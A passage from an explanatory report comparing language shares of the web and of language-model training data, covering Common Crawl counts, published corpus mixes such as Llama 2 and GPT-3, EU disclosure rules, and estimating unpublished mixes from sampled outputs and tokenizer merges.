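This is enough to reconcile the two on popular sites. If OBDILCI gives each version equal weight, 21.8% of the roughly 300 versions per 100 sites means that about 65 of those sites have an English version. W3Techs (2026) found English on 47.3% of its own top million in March 2026. Both can be right if about 47 sites in 100 are mainly in English and another 18 offer it as an additional language. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) presents the 22% as a correction of a strong bias towards English in earlier methods.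 This is a fair criticism of reading a share of sites as a share of content, but it doesn't show that W3Techs miscounted the sites.

The same arithmetic doesn't work for the whole web. OBDILCI puts the average across the web at 1.6 language versions per site, so a Chinese share of 19% would mean that about 30 of every 100 sites have a Chinese version. W3Techs finds Chinese on 1.3 of every 100. Counting the extra language versions can't explain a difference that large, and OBDILCI itself finds only 2.8% Chinese among the top million sites. The difference must come from the sites that popular lists leave out.

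OBDILCI argues that such lists are biased because they select for traffic and because the services behind the rankings capture a larger share of traffic in Europe than elsewhere. Both objections are reasonable, and W3Techs' figures also depend on how many of the top sites are included, with English at 58.6% of the top 1,000. But the whole-web shares are estimates, not counts of pages. OBDILCI (2024) calls an earlier study in this line of work "essentially a statistical work" based on many input sources, including the percentage of people online in each country and speaker numbers from Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages. If the estimate for Chinese or Hindi is high partly because many people speak the language and are online, it isn't independent evidence that those people have published a matching number of pages. The gap between the last two columns of the table shows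 a bias in the popular lists only if the last column is accurate.

English makes up 41% of the pages in Common Crawl's count. The count includes pages from every language version that the crawler fetches, so multilingual sites should bring the English share closer to OBDILCI's 22%. It may remain higher because English versions have more pages than their translations. The crawler may also reach English pages more easily, and it normally gets only one version of a site that chooses the language from the visitor's location or browser settings.

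Common Crawl's table is the best measure of the raw material of language models, since it counts the pages that developers download, and anyone can repeat the count. Its weaknesses are the language identifier and the crawler's selection of pages. W3Techs keeps a few enormous sites from dominating the result and is useful for finding which language a site's owner puts first, but it misses most of the content beyond the home page. OBDILCI's count for the top million sites is the better measure of which languages popular sites offer, though a ten-page translation may count as much as the full site it was made from. OBDILCI's whole-web estimate is the only one here that tries to include sites outside the crawls and rankings. Its figure of 19% for Chinese is best treated as a hypothesis about those sites until someone counts a sample of them.

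### Shares compared with speakers

The table below shows each language's share of Common Crawl pages divided by its speakers' share of the world's population, taken as 8.2 billion. A ratio above 1 means that the language's share of pages is larger than its speakers' share of the population. The speaker counts include second-language speakers. The counts for the first four languages are the rounded Ethnologue totals in Burkert and colleagues' list, and the others are approximate totals of the same kind.

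| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of Common Crawl pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 18.3% | 41.1% | 2.2 |
| German | 135 | 1.6% | 6.0% | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 13.4% | 5.0% | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.14 |
| Hindi | 600 | 7.3% | about 0.2% | 0.03 |
| Bengali | 280 | 3.4% | 0.1–1% | 0.03–0.3 |
| Swahili | 85 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1 |
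| Amharic | 60 | 0.7% | 0.0046% | 0.006 |

The page shares in the lower half of the table are less exact. The Hindi figure comes from *Chitrakshara*. The Bengali and Swahili figures are bands from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which groups languages by their Common Crawl share. The Amharic figure comes from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-generated reading of the official table for August 2026, and needs checking against that official table. The number of Swahili speakers is also very uncertain, with some estimates above 200 million.

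Hindi's 600 million speakers make up 7.3% of the world's 8.2 billion people, but Hindi accounts for 0.2% of the pages in the March crawl. Dividing the page share by the population share gives 0.027, so Hindi has about one thirty-seventh of the pages it would have if pages were proportional to speakers. The crawl has roughly one English page for every two English speakers, one Hindi page for every 150 Hindi speakers and one Amharic page for every 600 Amharic speakers. With OBDILCI's figure of 3.8% for Hindi's share of the whole web, the ratio would be 0.52, about nineteen times as high, so the choice of source affects the result more than rounding does.

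If pages were spread in proportion to speakers, every language would have a ratio of about 0.7, rather than 1, because many people speak more than one language. OBDILCI calculates from Ethnologue's data that there are 1.44 first- and second-language speakers for every first-language speaker. The population shares of all languages therefore add up to about 144%, while the page shares add up to 100%. By that standard, English has three times its proportional share of pages, and Chinese has about half. Counting only the roughly 400 million native speakers of English would raise its ratio to more than 8.

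Among languages with small shares of the crawl, speaker numbers explain little of the difference in share. Basque has the same share as Tamil, 0.049%, with less than a hundredth of the speakers. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has almost four times the share of Tagalog, which has 80 million. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's small share to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. Text that Filipinos write in English counts towards the English share.

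### How a crawl selects its pages

Common Crawl describes each monthly crawl as a sample of the web and tries to make it representative and diverse. It has no complete list of web pages to draw from at random, so it starts from addresses it already has and follows links.

The pages a crawl collects depend heavily on its starting addresses. For some crawls, Common Crawl began at the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and followed links for at most six steps. It also added samples from sitemaps, the lists of pages that many sites publish, and two to three million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. A site outside the top 60 million is included only if a path of at most six links leads to it or it is among the added addresses. An Amharic news site whose readers all arrive from Facebook posts may have no such path. Vaughan reports that volunteers have since supplied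 more than 4,700 addresses in languages other than English. That is a small number compared with 60 million, though each address can lead to many pages.

Following links favours languages that are already well represented. Pages link mostly to other pages in the same language or to English ones, so a crawler that starts from a mostly English list keeps finding English. It can easily collect a cluster of Bengali sites that link to one another once it has found one of them, but it may never find the first. Common Crawl concludes from its own statistics that its data have "always been biased towards English content", and this pattern of links is probably one reason.

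The crawler also takes only part of most large sites. The February 2026 crawl contained 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, according to Common Crawl, or about 46 pages per host. The crawler limits how much it takes from each server to avoid overloading it, which leaves the largest sites underrepresented. This has little effect on a language whose text is spread over many small company sites, but it can exclude much of the text in a language published mostly on a few big news sites, even if the crawler has found all of them.

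Some site owners block the crawler in their robots.txt files, and publishers have also sent Common Crawl legal requests to opt out. Common Crawl says that many specialists in search rankings block it by accident, unknowingly shutting their sites out of AI search. If English-language publishers block the crawler more often than others, the English share of the crawl falls even when the web's mix of languages stays the same. This could explain part of the recent decline from about 46% to 41%. Testing this would require comparing blocking rates by language over the same years.

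A crawler without an account cannot read a great deal of writing, including private groups, messaging apps and most posts behind a login. In places where people went online mainly by phone, much of their everyday writing may be in WhatsApp or Facebook groups, and much Chinese writing is inside WeChat. This text is missing from Common Crawl and from any count based on lists of websites.

Hindi's 0.2% share could therefore have several causes. Hindi speakers may publish in English, write Hindi in Latin letters that the language identifier misses, or write mostly in closed apps. The crawler may also miss open Hindi pages. Only the last is a fault in the crawl that better starting addresses could fix. One way to estimate how many pages the crawler misses is to ask Hindi speakers which sites they read, count the pages on those sites, and check how many are in Common Crawl's public index. If most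 are, the crawler's selection is not the main cause of the shortage.

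## Reading the published language mix of corpora and models

Less than half of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but English makes up about nine-tenths of the mostly web-based training text of several well-known models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), puts English at 93% of the words. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) puts it at 89.70% of the documents. Both models are long out of date, but people still quote these figures, partly because few developers have published comparable ones since.

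### How a corpus becomes nine-tenths English

The simplest way to build an English corpus is to discard text in every other language. OpenAI did this for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it thought the model was too small for several languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained. Some developers still use this method. In *about language distribution*, a discussion on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, Leon-Leee asked the makers of one public corpus which languages it contained. They replied that they kept a crawled document only if fastText ranked English first with a score of at least 0.65.

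For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl data from 2016 to 2019 by its resemblance to a set of high-quality reference texts, not by language. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI then added WebText2, which is a collection of linked web pages, along with two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. During training, it sampled some of these sources far more often than their size would suggest. The crawl supplied 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training mix, while the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

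These numbers give a rough idea of which step mattered most. If everything outside the crawl was in English, those sources supplied 40 of the 93 percentage points of English, and the crawl, at 60% of the mix, supplied the other 53. The filtered crawl was then about 88% English, or more if some of the books or linked pages were in other languages. If the 93% describes the collection before weighting, the same calculation gives 91%.

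Common Crawl's archive as a whole is around 46% English. To get from 46% to 88%, the processing must have kept English text at almost nine times the rate of other text:

(0.88 / 0.12) / (0.46 / 0.54) ≈ 8.6

The calculation mixes pages, words and tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the added sources and their weights account for only about five percentage points of the increase, and most of the rest probably came from the quality filter, which had no explicit rule about language. A filter trained on mostly English examples of good text is likely to give text in other languages low scores.

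Papers and forums can have a similar side effect, because developers add them for their technical content and nearly all of that content is in English. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) lists the sources of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. Common Crawl supplied 67% of the mix, and C4, an English corpus made from the same archive, supplied another 15%. Code from GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers from arXiv 2.5%, and the Stack Exchange forums 2%.

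Developers can also set the language mix directly. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose the amount of multilingual text by experiment, balancing the model's scores on English tests against its scores on multilingual ones. The final mix therefore depends on how much the developer values each set of scores, as well as on the supply of text.

### Recalculating the English share of Llama 2

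The Llama 2 paper includes a table of the languages in the model's pretraining data. Meta used fastText to identify each document's language and accepted a label if its score was at least 0.5. English made up 89.70% of the data and "unknown" 8.38%. The remaining 1.92% was almost entirely text in 26 other languages, led by German (0.17%) and French (0.16%).

It is easy to read 89.7% English as meaning that a tenth of the corpus was in other languages. In fact, fastText identified only about a fiftieth of it as such. Leaving out the unknown documents gives

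89.70 / (100 − 8.38) = 89.70 / 91.62 = 97.9%

and the other languages make up the remaining 2.1%.

Whether 97.9% is the better figure depends on what the unknown documents were. Meta says they were partly computer code. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mainly code, which is a stronger claim than Meta's. The table below shows the shares of natural-language documents under different assumptions about the unknown documents.

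| Assumption about the unknown documents | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| All code | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Half code, half text in other languages | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| All text in other languages | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| All English text | 98.1% | 1.9% |

GitHub supplied 4.5% of the first Llama model's training mix. If code made up a similar proportion of Llama 2's documents, it would account for only about half of the unknown part. The rest could be tables, lists of names, pages in several languages or text in languages that fastText handles badly. Some code may also have been counted as English. A figure in the high nineties seems most likely, but the published table doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

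The recalculation also reverses the comparison with GPT-3. Llama 2's corpus is less English than GPT-3's by the headline figures (89.7% against 93%), but more English once the unknown documents are excluded. The two models' figures use different units, but those for individual languages also suggest that Llama 2's corpus is more English. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of model safety in ten languages, gives French as 1.82% of GPT-3's data, more than eleven times its share of Llama 2's documents.

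*MEXA* (2024), which presents a method for testing English-centred models in other languages, notes that some large languages are missing from Meta's table. Arabic, Hindi and Turkish are absent, so each must have fallen below the table's cut-off of 0.005% of documents. Arabic accounts for 0.65% of the pages in Common Crawl, at least 130 times as much. *MEXA* suggests that Meta may have deliberately reduced the share of languages in non-Latin scripts. That would fit the absence of Arabic and Hindi, but Turkish uses Latin letters, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean are in the table.

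### Published mixes side by side

Meta describes the Llama 3 mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, measured in tokens. The other 92% includes code, so it is not the English share. Multilingual text makes up 9.6% of the tokens (8 / 83) if code is excluded, and 13.8% (8 / 58) if mathematics and reasoning are excluded too. The 13.8% figure is probably closest to the multilingual share of ordinary prose, though some of the mathematical text is also prose.

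The 8% is also a large amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the multilingual part was about 1.2 trillion, four times GPT-3's total training tokens. From GPT-3 to Llama 3, the share of text in languages other than English rose only from 7% to 8%, but the amount rose more than fiftyfold.

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites Anthropic for the figure that nearly 90% of the training data for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, was English. The paper does not give a unit or explain how code was counted, so the figure shows little more than that Claude 2 learned mostly from English.

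Estimates can also be mistaken for published figures when both appear in the same table. *All Languages Matter* lists the English share of training data as 92.65% for GPT-3, 89.70% for Llama 2 and 70.00% for Google's PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 figure is a rough guess. Google had used 22% non-English data for the earlier PaLM and a larger share for PaLM 2, which the paper assumed to be 30%. An asterisk marks the figure as an estimate, but the two decimal places suggest more precision than it has. The other two figures also use different units, words for GPT-3 and documents for Llama 2.

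Corpora that developers built to be multilingual have a very different language mix. BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, assembled the 1.6-terabyte ROOTS corpus to train its model BLOOM. English makes up about 30% of the bytes. The collaboration chose its languages first and then looked for text in them, so the corpus's mix depends less on the balance of languages in the web crawl than most corpora's mixes do.

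MADLAD-400 comes entirely from Common Crawl data up to August 2022. AllenAI's page hosting the corpus gives a document count for each language. English has 1.84 billion documents, and Russian, the second largest, has 402 million. By these counts, English makes up about 46% of the documents, close to its share of Common Crawl. Evidently a developer can filter a crawl heavily without making it 90% English.

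Filtering changed the balance among the other languages. Japanese is one of the largest languages in the crawl, but it has 22 million documents in MADLAD-400, fewer than Romanian with 35 million. One filter kept only lines with at least three words. Japanese, like Chinese, is written without spaces between words, so many of its lines may have counted as a single word. This probably explains much of the loss.

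FineWeb2 leaves out English, so its percentages have a different denominator from all the others. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on an open Swiss model of that name, reports that 13.3% of the documents in FineWeb2 version 2.0.1 are in Russian, 12.7% in Mandarin Chinese, 9.4% in German, 8.9% in Spanish and 8.2% in Japanese.

The shares in Apertus itself are different. For 20 large languages, its developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents, and for the rest they took a random sample. Russian's 605 million documents would shrink to about 61 million at the lower rate and 200 million at the higher one. Across all of pretraining, about 40% of the data was in languages other than English.

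Older figures for a model may also describe only one corpus it was trained on. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) estimated the language mix of the Falcon models' training data by labelling about 320 million documents from RefinedWeb, the web corpus their developers built for them. English was more dominant in these documents than in the training data of GPT-3 or Llama 2. But the developers mixed RefinedWeb with other collections before training, so the models' language mix may have been different.

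| Model or corpus | Year | Published mix | Unit | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 93% English | Words | All text |
| BLOOM (ROOTS) | 2022 | About 30% English | Bytes | All text and code |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 89.70% English | Documents | All documents, including 8.38% unknown |
| Claude 2 | 2023 | Nearly 90% English | Not given by Nayeem and Rafiei | Training data |
| MADLAD-400 | 2023 | About 46% English (added up from counts) | Documents | Web text in 419 languages |
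| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8% multilingual | Tokens | All text and code |
| FineWeb2 | 2025 | 13.3% Russian | Documents | Web text without English |
| Apertus | 2025 | About 40% not English | Tokens | All text and code |

The large differences in the table are real, since no choice of unit would turn BLOOM's 30% English into Llama 2's 90%. Differences of a few points, such as those between GPT-3, Claude 2 and Llama 2, could easily come from the unit or from how code is counted.

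### What a count of languages leaves out

Developers more often report how many languages a model covers than how much training text is in each. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), a study of what can be inferred about training data from tokenizers, quotes Meta's statement that over 5% of the Llama 3 data was non-English and covered more than 30 languages. If that 5% were split evenly among 30 languages, each would have about 0.17% of the data. An even split is very unlikely, so most of them probably had much less. The headline description of HPLT 3.0, 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, also omits how the text is divided among them.

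The number of languages in a corpus doesn't show how much text there is in each. About 20 of the 46 languages in ROOTS, the corpus used to train BLOOM, are African, but together they have only 0.4 gigabytes of text, or 0.025% of the corpus. Indonesian alone has 18 gigabytes.

In MADLAD-400, only about 50 of the 419 languages have more than a million documents, and around 300 have fewer than about 40,000. Yoruba, spoken by tens of millions of people in West Africa, has 52,067, or one for every 35,000 in English. The standard for including a language was low. The team that built the corpus looked at 20 documents in each language, mostly without being able to read them, and dropped a language only if it was clearly more than half noise or had no more than 20 documents. For many of the small languages, they found only Bible text. They left out the worst collections to avoid what they call "representation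 washing", a false impression of how multilingual a dataset is.

A long list of languages does not guarantee good results. Tanwar and colleagues wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries, and tested models on them in seven languages. Bloomz, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions in 46 languages, averaged 30%, and Aya, which covers 101 languages, averaged 32%, where guessing would give 25%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.6% and a small Llama 3 model 59%, although their developers had aimed at far fewer languages.

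This comparison does not show that multilingual training hurts performance, because the models also differ in age, design and amount of training. The average also hides differences between languages. On questions about monuments asked in Hindi, Aya scored 36% and the smaller Llama 2 model 4%, but on the same questions in English, Llama 2 scored 82% and Aya 64%. The number of languages a developer lists is a poor predictor of how well a model will work in any one of them.

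### How many developers publish a mix

Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. They included releases found by 29 August 2026. The language criterion requires developers to report, to two significant figures, the share of documents in each language that makes up at least 1% of the data, and to explain how they labelled languages.

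Two of the 41 releases, Llama 2 and the first group of Falcon models, met the criterion. Both date from 2023, and no later release in the sample met it. By comparison, developers stated the size of the training data for 37 of the 41. Llama 3.1, which the Llama 3 paper also covers, did not meet the criterion because Meta named the language identifier it used and the 176 languages the identifier covers, but not each language's share of the data.

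None of the 14 open-source releases met the criterion, although their developers publish enough about the data for others to rebuild it. This group includes BLOOM and OLMo, which *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* had singled out as rare examples of good information about languages. BLOOM may have missed the point because the criterion requires shares of documents and BigScience published its breakdown in bytes. A zero means something quite different for these models than for Llama 3.1, because outsiders can download their data and measure the language mix themselves, which they can't do for Llama 3.1.

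The criterion is also much easier to meet for a corpus with little besides English. English is the only identified language above 1% in Llama 2's data, so its developer would have needed to report only one percentage and the name of a tool. The developer of a model trained on FineWeb2's mix would have to report at least 14 languages.

Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for a first round of scoring, then both checked every decision against the documents. Their sample is not representative because it consists of models with public weights, nearly all with a technical report, and so leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The disclosure rate among all large models is probably lower than 2 in 41. The shortage of published mixes also affects research. In 2026, Takase and Honda still relied on Llama 2's three-year-old table to check their method of estimating unpublished mixes.

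### The European Union's summaries of training content

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). A guide by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, lists language and demographic coverage among the items in the template's general section.

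The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that providers need not disclose the exact composition of their data sources. They report the amount of text only by choosing one of three very broad ranges. A list of the languages covered, without percentages, therefore appears to be enough, which is a much weaker requirement than disclosing the language mix.

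This fits poorly with one of the Commission's stated aims, which is to let companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data and protect language and cultural diversity. A company that wants to offer a service in Maltese learns little from seeing Maltese on a list. The Commission asks for no more because it also has to protect trade secrets, and a developer's data mix is among the things competitors would most like to know.

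The general section also describes the data after pre-processing but before training. If a developer then samples Maltese text at ten times its share of that data, the summary does not have to show it.

Another part of the form may be more useful for studying languages. Providers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains. An outsider could visit those sites and record their languages, but the result would be rough because the list does not show how much text came from each site.

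Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, has found 80 published summaries. It also has a preliminary list of 46 models that need a summary but seem to have none, including several from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

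AIAL has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative behind Apertus and the OpenLLM France project received the highest grades. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. These grades cover the whole form and give particular weight to the needs of copyright holders, so a high grade does not mean that a provider has published amounts for each language. Readers who want to compare the answers on languages have to open each summary separately. AIAL reports that finding the summaries was the hardest part of its work, because providers have no common practice for publishing them.

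## Estimating a language mix that has not been published

Outsiders can look for evidence of an unpublished language mix in the text a model generates and in its tokenizer, which companies often release even for a closed model so that customers can work out what a query will cost. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of how developers choose their mixtures, treats both methods as ways to roughly profile closed models. Reliable percentages are hard to derive from generated text, even though it comes from the model itself. The tokenizer yields more precise percentages, but they may describe a different collection of text from the one the model was trained on.

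### Counting languages in a model's output

In pretraining, a model learns how documents begin. If 5% of the documents in its corpus start in French, a well-trained model given no prompt should begin in French about 5% of the time, and it will usually stay in French. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) concludes that unprompted text mirrors the pretraining data more directly than text that continues a given passage, although the resemblance weakened as the output got longer.

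Takase and Honda applied this idea to languages. They had six models each generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from an empty prompt, drawing every token at the probability the model gave it. If a document ended early, the program kept generating until the sequence reached full length. They then used FastText to give each sequence one language label. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, two generations of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma 3 and two models from Japan. The first row of the table repeats their Common Crawl sample for comparison.

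| Source (parameters) | English | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | German | Russian | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 77.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
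| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| LLM-jp-3 (1.8 billion) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sarashina2.2 (3 billion) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Takase and Honda conclude that even models designed to be multilingual lean heavily towards English compared with the web. This probably holds even if many of the English labels are wrong. FastText has no label for computer code, so it may count much of the code and mathematics in the output as English. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied nearly unprompted text from 16 models and found that programming and mathematics made up 22.7% of the Qwen models' output. If Qwen 3's sequences here contained the same share, and fastText had labelled all of it English, leaving it out would lower the English share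 from 73.4% to about 66%. The English share would fall to the crawl's 43% only if more than half of all the sequences were code or mathematics.

### Why the order is safer than the percentages

The individual percentages are much less certain. The sample is large enough to keep random error small, but models may generate languages in different proportions from those in their training data.

Takase and Honda checked this against Meta's language table for Llama 2. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of language pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.77 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.80 for the one with 13 billion. If there are no ties, 0.80 means that the rankings agree on 90% of the pairs. Runs of the larger model with two other random seeds gave 0.70 and 0.71. For three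 models whose developers have released the training data, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.63 (two sizes of LLM-jp) and 0.71 (OLMo).

These results support the order of the languages, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the shares. If a corpus is 90% English, 6% German and 4% French, an estimate of 50%, 30% and 20% gets a perfect score of 1. The paper's table of estimates lists Llama 2's published shares in place of the sampled ones, so readers can't see how far off the sampled percentages were.

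*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares estimated and documented percentages, but for kinds of text such as web pages, code and books rather than for languages. Its method samples a model's output, classifies it, and corrects the result for the classifier's known errors. The same correction could be made for languages using a language identifier's known precision and recall. With six kinds of text, the estimated and documented mixes overlapped by about 94 to 95% for OLMo-1B and two sizes of the first Llama model. But most of that overlap comes from web pages, which were 81% of OLMo-1B's data. Scientific papers were 2.30% of its data and 0.09% of the estimate, while Wikipedia was 0.10% of the data and 2.04% of the estimate, so both estimates were wrong by a factor of 20 or more. If the same holds for languages, a sampled English share could be within a few points of the truth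 while the shares for German or Hindi are almost meaningless. *LLMSurgeon* leaves multilingual corpora to future work.

Meta's disclosure for Llama 3 allows one check on a language percentage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts multilingual text at 8% of tokens, and 7.7% of Llama 3.1's sampled sequences were not in English. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the first figure is a share of tokens and the second is a share of sequences. Assuming that Llama 3.1 had the same English share as Llama 2 (89.7%) would also have given an estimate within three points of Meta's figure.

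The breakdown also looks odd, because the sampled shares imply that Llama 3.1 was trained on almost nine times as much Chinese as German, although the crawl sample has more German. Meta has not published the shares for individual languages that could show whether this is right. Takase and Honda rely on the same kind of share to estimate that Llama 3.1 was trained on 274 billion Japanese tokens, and they use that estimate to compare training costs.

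### Small models and tuned models

Most of the models in the table are among the smaller ones in their families. The Qwen 3 estimate, for example, comes from a model with 4 billion parameters, but the family includes one with 32 billion. Size made little difference to the correlations for Llama 2 and LLM-jp, which is some reassurance. However, a developer may train different sizes on different mixes, and a small model may learn rare languages less well than a large one.

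Tuning is a bigger problem. When Takase and Honda tried versions of Llama 2 that had been trained further after pretraining, the correlations fell to 0.62 and 0.60, so they used only pretrained models for their estimates. Companies usually offer closed models only in tuned form, behind a chat interface that wraps each message in a template. Kwon and Zou found that with a template, a model often responds to a vague opening by asking what the user wants, which reveals little about its training data. Any written prompt also biases the output towards the prompt's own language.

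Even without a template, tuned models have tendencies that can distort a count. More than half of the text from OpenAI's gpt-oss models was programming or mathematics. Less than 0.2% was about law, though Kwon and Zou note that the models are not necessarily worse than others on legal tests. About 10% of the Qwen outputs broke down into repeated phrases, some of them in Chinese, and a language count would include these unless someone removed them. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. For OLMo-1B, Luo and colleagues measured an overlap of 94% with neutral prompts but 23% with prompts in the style of an explanatory article.

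### How a tokenizer's merges limit the possible mix

Most language models use tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm splits a collection of text into single bytes, which in English are single letters. It then counts all pairs of neighbours within words and joins the most frequent pair into a new token, repeating both steps until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The tokenizer stores these joins, called merges, in order, so each merge shows which pair was most frequent at that step.

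*Data Mixture Inference* uses this order to work out the mix of the text. In a constructed example, a tokenizer's training text is part English and part Spanish, and its first two merges are *t+h* and then *d+e*. An outsider takes samples of both languages and counts how often three pairs occur per 1,000 letters:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| *t+h* | 30 | 1 |
| *d+e* | 8 | 24 |
| *i+n* | 20 | 9 |

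Let *x* be the English share of the mix. Because *t+h* came before *d+e*,

30*x* + 1(1 − *x*) ≥ 8*x* + 24(1 − *x*)

and English must make up at least 51.1%. Because *d+e* then came before *i+n*,

8*x* + 24(1 − *x*) ≥ 20*x* + 9(1 − *x*)

and English can make up at most 55.6%. With 50% English, *d+e* would have been the first merge, and with 60%, *i+n* would have been the second.

Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, each chosen over many other candidate pairs, so the inequalities narrow the possible mixes to a very small range. Some inequalities also contradict one another, because an outsider's samples never exactly match the hidden text. The method therefore allows violations and uses linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to find the mix that minimizes their total.

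The method is very accurate when the outsider has the same kind of text that the tokenizer was trained on. For tokenizers trained on known mixes of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. When the tokenizers were trained on web pages but the samples came from Wikipedia, the error rose to about 1.7 points, which is small for English but larger than the share of most languages. Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, as those of the first Llama and Gemma models do, are also harder to analyse. In a test of this type of tokenizer, the typical error was about 0.9 points even with matching text.

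The table shows the shares of bytes that *Data Mixture Inference* estimated in 2024 for models of that time and earlier. English is the remainder after the other two columns.

| Tokenizer | English | Other languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 3.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 3.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.2% | 39.0% | 32.8% |
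| Mistral Nemo | 35.1% | 46.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 21.3% | 48.5% | 30.2% |

The share of text in languages other than English clearly rose between OpenAI's tokenizers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Excluding code, these languages made up about 9% of the training text for the GPT-3.5 tokenizer and 58% for the GPT-4o tokenizer. The estimates for single languages need more caution. Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers, makes up an estimated 0.2% of the GPT-4o text, twice as much as Marathi, a major language of India. This is probably an error, because the sample of Lojban was only 1.5 megabytes.

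### Why tokenizer data and model data differ

A developer usually trains the tokenizer separately from the model and on less text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which looks for tokens that a model has hardly learned, explains that, as a result, some strings are frequent enough in the tokenizer's text to become tokens but almost never occur in the model's text. A model may produce garbled output when given one of these tokens.

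Developers also have reasons to train the tokenizer on a different language mix from the model's. Adding more Hindi to the tokenizer's training text reduces the computation needed to process Hindi later, even if the model itself is trained on little Hindi. And because a tokenizer often serves several models, its mix may reflect plans for future models.

For Llama 3, Meta took the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. Languages other than English make up an estimated 48.5% of the text used to learn the added merges, about six times the multilingual share that Meta reported for the model's training tokens. Estimates from the added merges and from the model's output also differ on whether German or Chinese is more common. The merges point to 2.2% German and 0.3% Chinese, while the output had 0.3% German and 2.6% Chinese, so at least one method gives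 the wrong order for the training data.

The gpt-oss models show even more clearly that a tokenizer can be a poor guide to a model's language mix. OpenAI trained them on mostly English text with an extended version of the GPT-4o tokenizer, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Anyone who inferred their mix from that tokenizer would have concluded that most of the ordinary text was in languages other than English.

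Older estimates show the same problem, but real differences are hard to distinguish from errors in them. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train the first Llama tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. The paper suggests that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books. But the method estimated at least 7% books for every tokenizer it examined, and it had the most difficulty separating different kinds of English text, so some of the gap may come from the method.

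### Newer work on tokenizers

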